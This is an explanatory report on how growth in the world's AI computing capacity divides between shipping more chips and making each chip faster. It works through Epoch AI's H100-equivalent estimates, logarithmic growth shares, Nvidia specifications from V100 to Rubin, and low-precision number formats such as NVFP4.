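# How growth in the world's AI computing capacity divides between more chips and faster chips

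## The quantities involved and how growth is divided between them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. The world's AI computing capacity grows because manufacturers ship more chips and because new chips do more arithmetic per second than their predecessors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and that both causes have contributed. The share of growth attributed to each depends more than one might expect on the definitions used.

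### Chips, operations and generations

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists the features that distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors, including support for the compact number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, and very fast memory. Nvidia sells the most AI chips and calls them GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own.

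The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication, and "floating-point" refers to numbers that the chip stores as a set of digits and an exponent. Halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles the rate, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. The figure is also the maximum on the maker's specification sheet, which chips seldom reach in real work. Makers often advertise a still higher "sparse" rate, which applies only when a fixed fraction of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI both exclude sparse rates.

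Nvidia has released a new generation of chips every two or three years. The dates below for Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains how Epoch AI estimates sales.

| Generation | Main chips | First shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 |
| Ampere | A100 | June 2020 |
| Hopper | H100, then H200 | late 2022; 2024 |
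| Blackwell | B200, then B300 | late 2024; mid-2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 |

The H200 and B300 are mid-cycle updates, with more memory than the chips they followed. Nvidia also made the A800, the H800 and the much weaker H20 for China, to comply with US export rules. Nvidia has only just begun to ship Rubin, and Epoch AI notes that the company had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

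### Stock and additions

The compute stock is the total peak performance of all AI chips delivered so far. Additions are the capacity of the chips sold in one quarter or one year. A hypothetical chipmaker illustrates how differently the two grow. In its first year it sells 100 chips, each with a performance of 1 unit. Every year after that, it sells 50% more chips than the year before, and the new chips are twice as fast as the previous year's.

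| Year | Chips sold | Performance of each | Capacity added | Chips in stock | Capacity of stock | Average in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 300 | 250 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 225 | 4 | 900 | 475 | 1,300 | 2.7 |

In year 3 a new chip has a performance of 4, while the average chip in the stock has 2.7, because the stock still includes 250 older, slower chips. Older chips also lower the average in the real stock. Epoch AI estimated that in late 2024 the Ampere generation still supplied 21% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips, about a year after A100 sales had dwindled to almost nothing. Its share of the number of chips must have been much larger, since an A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100.

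Some estimates of the stock subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI does not do so in its current sales database, arguing that recent shipments are so large that old chips hardly matter. This is a reasonable argument for capacity but a weaker one for the number of chips. If the invented maker's customers scrapped every first-year chip at the end of year 3, the stock would lose 8% of its capacity but 21% of its chips, and average capacity per chip would jump from 2.7 to 3.2. The database also counts chips at delivery, though data centers may not switch them on until some time later.

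### Growth factors and their logarithms

For a stock or for a year's additions, one identity always holds:

capacity = number of chips × average performance per chip

By the definition of an average, the capacity added in a year equals the number of chips sold times their average performance, so the growth factors of the two multiply. The hypothetical chipmaker sold 1.5× as many chips in year 2 as in year 1, and their average performance was 2× as high, so the capacity added grew 1.5 × 2 = 3×.

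Subtraction gives two answers for how much of that tripling came from the extra chips. Capacity added rose by 200 units, from 100 to 300. If the chips are counted first, the 50 extra ones at the old performance contribute 50 units, or 25% of the rise. If performance is counted first, the faster design adds 100 units across the original 100 chips, and the 50 extra chips, now at a performance of 2, contribute the other 100 units, or 50%. The answers differ because some of the new capacity depends on the extra chips also being faster, and subtraction doesn't determine which cause that part belongs to.

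Logarithms remove the ambiguity, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With natural logarithms (any base gives the same shares):

- number of chips: ln 1.5 = 0.405
- performance per chip: ln 2 = 0.693
- total: ln 3 = 1.099

Each part's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of total growth. This comes to 37% for the number of chips (0.405 ÷ 1.099) and 63% for performance per chip (0.693 ÷ 1.099). The shares no longer depend on the order of counting. They are also the same for growth over a whole period and for the equivalent yearly rate, since converting to a yearly rate divides all three logarithms by the same number of years.

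A share can be negative. If a maker ships 0.8× as many chips and each is 2.5× as fast, capacity doubles, and the shares are −32% for the number of chips and 132% for performance. A negative share for the number of chips is expected in a year when a maker replaces many small chips with fewer large ones.

Economists use a similar method, growth accounting, to divide the growth of national output among capital, labour and a remainder. In both cases, the shares describe the growth that occurred, not what would have happened otherwise. The number of chips and the performance of each chip trade off against each other. A B200 contains two compute dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer) where an H100 contains one, so a factory that switches from H100s to B200s gets fewer chips out of its supply of dies. A 63% share for performance therefore does not mean that capacity would have grown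 only 37% as much if chip design had not changed.

Pilz and colleagues found that in the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year, so total performance grew about 2.5× a year. Because the two factors are equal, each accounts for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI adds up different types of chips using a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The 8-bit formats are FP8 (floating-point) and INT8 (integer). Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit operations because it understands that they are widely used to run AI models and, at major laboratories, to train them.

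An A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2022, for example, converts 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100e.

H100e measures capacity, not the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, the stock contained roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. These round figures imply that the average chip in the stock was worth roughly three-quarters of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 averaged about 1.4 H100e, so the average for the real stock lags well behind the average for new chips, as it does in the invented table.

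### How the average can rise when no chip improves

Suppose a company sells two chips, one with a performance of 1 and the other with a performance of 4. In the first year, the weaker chip makes up 80% of sales, so the average performance per chip is 1.6. The next year it makes up half of sales, and the average is 2.5. The average has risen by a factor of 1.56, although neither chip has improved.

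Taken literally, every rise in the average is of this kind, since a chip's specification does not change after it leaves the factory. A B200 is a different model, and no H100 ever became one. To give "better models" a meaning, one has to sort chips into lines, such as a maker's flagship and its cheaper chip, and treat each new model as the successor of the previous one in its line. Let s be a line's share of the chips sold and p the performance of its current model, with 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later, and let Σ mean the sum over all lines. Then:

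average₁ ÷ average₀ = (Σ s₁p₀ ÷ Σ s₀p₀) × (Σ s₁p₁ ÷ Σ s₁p₀)

The first bracket is the mix effect, in which buyers' choices change while performance stays at its old level. The second is the gain from better models, given the new choices. If the strong line in the example also improves from 4 to 6 in the second year, the average reaches 3.5, a rise of 2.19×. The formula divides this rise into 1.56× from the mix and 1.40× from the better model. Because the brackets multiply, their logarithms fit into the earlier scheme, which then divides growth in capacity into three parts instead of two.

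The order of the calculation matters again. Measuring the improvement at the old pattern of choices changes the factors to 1.75× for the mix and 1.25× for the better model. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the two versions, which gives 1.65× and 1.32×. The result still depends on how chips are grouped into categories, and there is no official scheme for this.

A change in the mix of chips sold can also lower their average performance. In early 2024, Nvidia began selling the H20, which has only 0.15 H100e of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the average Nvidia AI chip sold fell from about 0.96 to 0.83 H100e in one quarter as a result, although the H100 was no slower. In a more recent case, the average rose. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reported that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of the year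 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled. Average performance therefore rose about 1.2×, which Epoch AI attributes to a shift toward more powerful chips. By the logarithmic rule, growth in the number of chips accounts for 72% of the doubling.

A mix effect can appear in the estimates even when nobody's purchases have changed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a January 2026 revision in which the organisation assumed that Google had moved to newer TPU models sooner than it had thought, and also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's profit margins. The revision raised estimated TPU capacity by 36% but the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, so estimated average performance per TPU rose by nearly 30%. Outsiders usually know a company's spending on chips better than they know which models it bought, and an error about the models mostly affects the performance side of the split.

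### Three choices that alter any split

This report counts chips by the package as sold, so a B200 is one chip. Nvidia has at times counted dies instead. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which You et al. read as 3 million packages with two dies each. The choice of unit doesn't affect total capacity, but it changes how growth is divided between quantity and performance. If a buyer replaces H100s with the same number of B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e, all of the growth comes from performance when chips are counted by package. When they are counted by die, the number of chips doubles, and about three-quarters of the growth comes from quantity.

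Some published splits leave the package out altogether. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in April 2025 that the world's stock would grow 2.25× a year, from 1.65× in chip production and 1.35× in chip efficiency. Quantity accounts for 63% of that growth, compared with the half that Pilz and colleagues' figures imply. But the forecast measured efficiency by performance density, which is performance for a given area of silicon, so a chip that gains speed by using more silicon adds to production, and the two results are closer than they look.

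**The split depends on the precision at which speed is measured.** Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one at 16 bits and adds an 8-bit mode, which the old chip lacked, at twice its own 16-bit rate. The improvement is 2× measured at 16 bits and 4× measured by the fastest format each chip offers. If 1.5× as many chips are sold, quantity accounts for 37% of the growth on the first measure and 23% on the second. The choice of precision also changes total growth, which the definition of a chip does not. One compromise is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits and so rates this chip at 2× in either format. Epoch AI argues that the choice makes little difference in most cases, because peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits. The exceptions are new generations that add a format the old one lacked.

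The split between quantity and speed depends on whether growth is measured in the stock or in additions to it. Between years 2 and 3 of the invented table, quantity accounts for 37% of the growth in additions but 54% of the growth in the stock, although both figures come from the same sales. If the maker kept up the same pace, the stock's split would move slowly toward that of additions, with quantity still accounting for 48% of the stock's growth a year later.

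Published figures sometimes confuse total capacity with additions to it. Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that total available capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, which are additions. The difference matters because total capacity and additions end up growing at the same rate only if growth is steady, and it was far from steady over those years. By Epoch AI's later estimate, additions grew roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year from 2024 on.

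## What specification sheets show about each generation

Specification sheets show how much faster each new chip is, regardless of how many the maker sells. The gain depends on the number format, so *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures Nvidia's progress separately at each precision. Sixteen-bit precision is convenient for comparing AI chips because every Nvidia flagship since the V100 has dedicated circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. From the A100 on, the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, run at the same speed.

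### Six Nvidia chips at 16 bits

Removing the sparsity bonus takes some care because Nvidia reports it inconsistently. For the A100, Nvidia lists both speeds, 312 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity and 624 trillion with it. The H100 datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) gives 1,979 trillion, which includes sparsity, so the comparable speed is half that. Nvidia's current page for eight-chip servers lists eight B200s at 36,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity and eight Rubins at 32,000 trillion without it. Without sparsity, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200, but a reader who overlooks the footnotes will think it is 11% slower.

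The table below leaves sparsity out. TDP, or thermal design power, is the maximum sustained power a chip may draw.

| Chip | First shipped | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Compute dies | Transistors (billions) | TSMC process | TDP (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 1 | 21.1 | 12 nm | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1 | 54.2 | 7 nm | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1 | 80 | 4N | 700 |
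| B200 | 2024 | 2,250–2,500 | 2 | 208 | 4NP | 1,000–1,200 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250–2,500 | 2 | 208 | 4NP | 1,100–1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2 | 336 | N3P | 1,800–2,300 (unofficial) |

The V100 and A100 figures come from Nvidia (2020), which compared the two chips when it launched the A100. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives matching figures for the A100, H100 and B200 without sparsity. For Rubin, the speed comes from Nvidia, the transistor count from Nvidia's description of the architecture, and the manufacturing process from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Rubin's power figure is the least well supported because it rests on rumours that the GPU-rental company Vast.ai repeated in *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

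The table gives ranges for Blackwell because the same chip can be installed in two ways. A B200 on an eight-chip board reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s with a power limit of 1,000 watts. Nvidia rates each B200 in the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them, at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, with a power limit of up to 1,200 watts. The B300 has the same two speeds. The older chips also have variants, and the table uses the modules made for dense servers. The plug-in card version of the V100 reaches only 112 trillion FLOP/s, according to Nvidia (2019), and that of the H100 reaches about 756 trillion.

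| Step | Gain at 16 bits | Years between first shipments | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | about 3 | 1.36× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | about 2.4 | 1.6× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3–2.5× | about 2 | 1.5–1.6× |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.6–1.8× | about 2 | 1.3× |
| V100 to Rubin | 32× | about 9.4 | 1.45× |

A 32-fold increase is five doublings, so 16-bit speed has doubled about every 1.9 years. The B300 did not raise 16-bit speed, because Nvidia used that update to raise 4-bit speed and add memory. Rubin's 16-bit gain is the smallest of the four steps, apparently because Nvidia again focused on shorter formats. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times that of a rack-mounted B200.

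### Tensor cores and clock speed

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. With the V100, Nvidia added tensor cores, each of which multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third. The product has 16 entries, and each entry takes four multiplications and four additions, so a tensor core completes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per cycle.

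Verda, a company that rents out GPUs, calculates a chip's peak speed by multiplying the number of tensor cores by the clock speed and the operations each core performs per cycle. For the V100, 640 cores × 128 operations × 1.53 billion cycles per second comes to about 125 trillion operations per second, which matches the datasheet.

| Chip | Tensor cores | Multiply-adds per core per cycle (16-bit) | Clock (GHz) |
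|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 640 | 64 | 1.53 |
| A100 | 432 | 256 | 1.41 |
| H100 | 528 | 512 (inferred) | 1.83 (inferred) |
| Blackwell, in a rack | 640 | 1,024 (inferred) | 1.9 (inferred) |
| Rubin | 896 | 1,024 (inferred) | 2.2 (inferred) |

The inferred entries come from working the formula backward. *H100 white paper*, a set of notes on Nvidia's own document, lists 528 tensor cores and a clock of 1.78 GHz. At that clock, the H100's rated speed requires about 1,050 operations per core per cycle. Operations per core have grown by powers of two, so the true number is almost certainly 1,024, at a slightly higher clock. Nvidia's article on the B300 lists 640 tensor cores in the full Blackwell Ultra design. To reach the rated speed, they would need a clock of 3.8 GHz at 512 multiply-adds each, which is implausible, or 1.9 GHz at 1,024 multiply-adds each. If Nvidia switches off some cores in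 the chips it sells, the clock must be a little higher.

Nvidia describes Rubin's tensor cores as doing twice as much per cycle as Blackwell's, but this probably applies only to formats shorter than 16 bits. If it applied at 16 bits, Rubin's rating would imply a clock of only 1.1 GHz, about half the speed expected from the other chips. Rubin's 16-bit gain therefore probably comes from having 1.4 times as many cores and a clock about 14% faster.

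From the V100 to Rubin, the work each tensor core does per clock cycle rose 16-fold, while the number of cores and the clock speed each rose about 1.4×. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in work per core per cycle accounts for 80% of the 32-fold gain in speed. Nvidia's A100 has a third fewer tensor cores than the V100 and a slower clock, yet it is 2.5 times as fast because each core does much more per cycle.

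### Transistors, silicon area and power

Wider tensor cores need more transistors, which a chipmaker can add by packing them more tightly or by using more silicon. Until Blackwell, Nvidia could only pack them more tightly, because the V100, A100 and H100 dies (815, 826 and 814 square millimetres) were already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Transistor density rose from 26 million per square millimetre in the V100 to 66 million in the A100 and 98 million in the H100.

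The names of manufacturing processes exaggerate how much circuits have shrunk. In a lecture published in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, called the numbers in them "a little bit made up". Going from 28 to 4 nanometres would be a sevenfold reduction, but he said the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the measure that matters, fell by slightly less than a factor of three.

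Dividing each chip's 16-bit speed by its transistor count separates extra transistors from better use of them:

- V100: 5,900 FLOP/s per transistor
- A100: 5,800
- H100: 12,400
- B200: 10,800 to 12,000
- Rubin: 11,900

More transistors account for all of the A100's gain. The H100 is the exception, with 3.2 times the A100's speed from only 1.48 times as many transistors. Its clock is 1.30 times as fast, and each transistor contributes 1.65 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle. Since then, speed has grown only in proportion to the number of transistors. From the V100 to Rubin, speed rose 32-fold: 2× from the second die, 8× from more transistors on each die and 2× from more speed per transistor. On a logarithmic scale, these factors account for 20%, 60% and 20% of the gain.

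This is consistent with the 80% share for wider tensor cores. Both calculations break down the same 32× increase, one by how Nvidia arranged the arithmetic and the other by the silicon it had available.

Power limits how many circuits can work at once and how fast the clock can run, though it does not appear in the formula for peak speed. The H100's faster clock came with a 75% higher power limit than the A100's. The comparison is cleaner for Blackwell, where the same silicon is rated 11% faster in an installation with a 1,200-watt limit than in one with a 1,000-watt limit. Verda notes that GPUs under heavy load often can't hold their peak clock, so a higher power limit also brings a chip closer to the speed on its datasheet.

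### Dally's breakdown of a 5,000-fold gain

Dally's own breakdown starts earlier and includes the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) put the improvement at 1,000× in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200 and put the improvement at 5,000× in 12 years.

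| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | none | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Dally's total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The factors multiply to the totals, apart from a 4% gap in the later version that rounding can explain. They also fit the ratings on his chart, which rise from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X to 4,000 trillion for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200. The chart's axis label, "Int8 TOPS", is misleading, because the K20X's figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, the V100's is for 16-bit, and the B200's is for 4-bit with sparsity.

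"Complex instructions" are mainly the tensor cores. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, however little arithmetic the instruction performs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), based on an old 45-nanometre process. The arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiply-add (two operations) takes 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy goes to overhead. The V100's matrix instruction performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules before overhead. With overhead included, energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold reduction that is reasonably close to Dally's 12.5×.

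Dally bases his factor for number formats on the multiplier circuit. The circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the number of bits twice, which gives the 16× in the 2023 version. In the lecture, Dally describes the step from 8 bits to 4 as almost another fourfold saving. That would bring the factor close to 64×, but his total for number formats is 32×.

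Dally's efficiency figure is also hard to reconcile with his list. He reports that operations per unit of energy rose 1,250×. In the lecture he derives the process factor from performance per watt and explains number formats, instructions and sparsity by the energy they save. Those four factors multiply to 2,400×, nearly twice the reported efficiency gain. The breakdown ranks the causes credibly, but the individual factors in it could easily be off by a good deal even though their product is right.

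Number formats and sparsity together contribute 64×, about half of the 5,000× on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 75× is equivalent to 1.43× a year over 12 years, very close to the 1.45× a year in the datasheets since 2017. The match is partly luck, because much of Dally's gain from complex instructions came with the V100 and so predates the datasheet comparison.

### One Blackwell chip or two dies

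In the same lecture, Dally said that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" with Blackwell, because what it calls one GPU consists of two dies, each about as large as a die can be. The rack version of the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, but each of its dies is only 1.26 times as fast as the H100's single die. The version on eight-chip boards is 2.3 times as fast per package and 1.14 times as fast per die. Over two years, the speed of a die of roughly the same size therefore rose by 7% to 12% per year.

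Most of Blackwell's gain in speed per package comes from using more silicon. If a chipmaker with a fixed supply of wafers switches from H100s to B200s, it makes roughly half as many packages, and their combined speed is only 14% to 26% higher.

There are good reasons to count packages, however. Customers buy and install the package as a unit, and two H100s would be a poor substitute for a B200. The B200's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, about 11 times the rate at which an H100 can communicate with other GPUs. They share a cache and behave as one processor to a programmer. Nvidia had sold GPUs with several dies before, including the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a relatively slow switch on the circuit board connected the K80's dies. A B200 on an eight-chip board also draws at most 1,000 watts, compared with 1,400 for a pair of H100s.

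Nvidia still appears able to make individual dies faster. Rubin has two dies, as Blackwell does, and each is 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one of Blackwell's, so the gain per die equals the gain per package. To repeat the benefit of going from one die to two, Nvidia would have to double the number of dies again. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 1.45× a year per package and 1.34× a year per die.

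Nvidia has switched between counting packages and counting dies as GPUs. It named the GB200 NVL72 rack after its 72 packages. At the company's conference in March 2025, Jensen Huang proposed that "GPU" should mean a die, and Nvidia began calling the coming Rubin rack NVL144. But TechSpot's report on a later presentation has the NVL144 name alongside a board with "two Rubin GPUs", which are packages. By January 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) covered the launch, Nvidia had changed the rack's name to NVL72. If Nvidia had kept counting dies, one Rubin "GPU" would have a 16-bit speed of 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is lower than the published figure for a B200 package.

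### Longer trends and other makers

Epoch AI reports that machine learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. It bases this figure on its hardware database, which covers more than 180 accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The overview that gives the figure does not explain how Epoch AI fitted the trend or which number formats it used.

Another comparison in the overview suggests that the formats vary from chip to chip. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at six times that of the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016, and its computation per dollar at 17 times the P100's, which together make the H100 about 100 times as fast. At 16 bits it is only 47 times as fast, since the P100 reached 21.2 trillion FLOP/s. Comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed gives 93×, much closer to 100×. If Epoch AI fitted the 1.6× trend to each chip's fastest format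 in the same way, part of that growth comes from shorter formats. Nvidia's flagships alone would then give a steeper trend, because 100× in six years is almost 2.2× a year. A fit across many accelerators, including slower and cheaper ones, could produce the lower figure.

Del Sozzo and colleagues get nearly the same result without mixing number formats. They find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, without sparsity, doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025, or 1.62× a year. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's rate of progress, for combining formats from 16 bits down to 4, which they calculate nearly doubles the apparent rate. They also fault earlier studies for giving rarely used chips too much weight and for treating tensor-core speeds separately from ordinary ones. Some of those studies found 16-bit growth rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower, or roughly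 1.25× to 1.36× a year.

Their 1.62× a year is higher than the 1.45× in the datasheets from the V100 on, and the starting point probably explains most of the difference. Nvidia first built 16-bit arithmetic into its hardware with the P100, which had no tensor cores. The V100, which added them a year later, was 5.9 times as fast. Measured from the P100, growth to Rubin is about 1.7× a year. A figure near 1.6× therefore fairly describes the past decade at fixed precision, but it includes the one-time gain from tensor cores. For analyzing the growth of the chip stock since 2017, 1.45× is the better estimate of how much Nvidia's flagships improved each year at 16 bits.

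Other makers' chips have improved as well. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest data-center GPUs of each year and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead, though not by enough to shift the market. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The average TPU was therefore equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, about the same as a B200.

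Chips rank differently by performance per dollar. In its analysis of chip spending from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimated that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e provided 3.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, and Amazon's Trainium2 provided 2.5 times as much. Google and Amazon design these chips for themselves and pay roughly what they cost to produce, while buyers of Nvidia's chips also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A slower chip can rank higher on this measure if it is cheap enough, but a company that chooses it will need more chips to reach the same capacity.

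## How lower-precision formats raise the measured gain

From the V100 to Rubin, Nvidia's flagship chips became 32 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Measured by the shortest format each chip supports, the gain is about 280-fold. The second figure is larger because newer chips can also work with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which they process faster. That larger gain is real only if AI models still work well in the shorter formats.

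### How a number's bits are divided

A floating-point number is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select a point between that power and the next. The 4-bit format FP4, for example, stores 3 as +1.5 × 2, where the mantissa gives the 1.5 and the exponent gives the 2. Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can hold, and extra mantissa bits put neighbouring values closer together.

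| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Nearest value to 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2.6992 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.7031 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2.75 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |

BF16 gives up precision to cover the same range as a 32-bit number, so values rarely overflow during training. FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

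Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles throughput because the wires and registers that feed a tensor core carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so they can deliver twice as many numbers. The multipliers can keep up because each multiplication takes about a quarter of the work. Shorter numbers also mean less data to move to and from memory, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026). The doubling is a rule of thumb, and a designer can exceed it by giving more silicon to one format.

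The switch to tensor cores has mattered more than the step from 16 bits to 8. Epoch AI finds that, on average, tensor cores are about 11 times as fast at 16 bits as ordinary circuits are at 32 bits, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Its figure for the H100 with 8-bit integers is 59 times, but that matches the chip's rating with sparsity, and the figure without sparsity is about 30.

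### Shared scaling factors

FP4 alone would be almost useless, because the numbers in a neural network vary far more in size than its eight magnitudes allow. Chips therefore store FP4 numbers in small blocks, each with a shared scaling factor. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main schemes. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and a scaling factor that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scaling factor, which can take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also applies one 32-bit factor to the entire matrix to keep the block factors within FP8's range.

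If a block contains 13.5, 4.6, −2.3 and 0.9, then, leaving aside the factor for the whole matrix, the scaling factor should be 13.5 ÷ 6 = 2.25, which maps the largest number onto 6, the largest FP4 value. FP8 can store 2.25 exactly. The nearest factors that MXFP4 can store are 2 and 4, and only 4 avoids an overflow. The chip divides each number by the factor, rounds to the nearest FP4 value and multiplies by the factor when it needs the result.

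| Original | NVFP4 (factor 2.25) | MXFP4 (factor 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 6 × 2.25 = 13.5 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 4.6 | 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| −2.3 | −1 × 2.25 = −2.25 | −0.5 × 4 = −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125 | 0 |

In this block, MXFP4 doesn't use the FP4 values 4 and 6, and it loses the smallest number entirely. NVFP4 is more accurate but takes slightly more space, at 4.5 bits per number compared with 4.25 for MXFP4, including the block factor.

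A very large number (an outlier) causes large rounding errors in either scheme. If the block also contained 120, the NVFP4 factor would be 20, so the 13.5 would become 10 and the three smaller numbers would become zero. Smaller blocks limit the damage because an outlier affects only its own block.

### Three yardsticks for the same chips

The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The Blackwell rows are for chips installed in racks. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, both Blackwell chips run 8-bit formats at twice their 16-bit speed. At 4 bits, the B200 runs at four times its 16-bit speed and the B300 at six times.

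| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | none | none |
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 (integers only) |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for running models on Rubin and 35,000 trillion for training them. The higher figure relies on a compression feature, so the lower one makes a fairer comparison. It is exactly twice the 8-bit rate.

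The V100's tensor cores have no 8-bit mode, so the comparison below uses its 16-bit speed on every row.

| Yardstick | V100 to B200 | V100 to B300 | V100 to Rubin | Yearly growth to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16-bit | 20× | 20× | 32× | 1.45× |
| Fixed 8-bit | 40× | 40× | 140× | 1.69× |
| Shortest format | 80× | 120× | 280× | 1.82× |

How growth divides between more chips and faster chips depends on the number format used to measure capacity. If the number of chips grows 1.6× a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found in leading supercomputers, and every chip is a current Nvidia flagship, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 56% of growth in capacity at 16 bits, 47% at 8 bits and 44% in the shortest format.

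Comparing chips at their shortest formats can also distort the measured gain from a single generation. The A100 could multiply 4-bit integers, but Nvidia dropped that mode from the H100. By this measure the H100 is only 1.6 times as fast as the A100, although it is 3.2 times as fast at both 16 and 8 bits.

The choice of format matters for Rubin chips. Epoch AI's point that it seldom matters holds for the A100, the H100 and the B200, each of which runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But a Rubin chip is worth about 8.8 H100s at 8 bits and only 4 at 16 bits. A company that replaces its B300s with the same number of Rubin chips gets 3.5 times the speed at 8 bits, 2.3 times at 4 bits and 1.6 times at 16 bits. As Rubin shipments grow, the stock of computing capacity will therefore rise much faster when measured in H100e than when measured at 16 bits.

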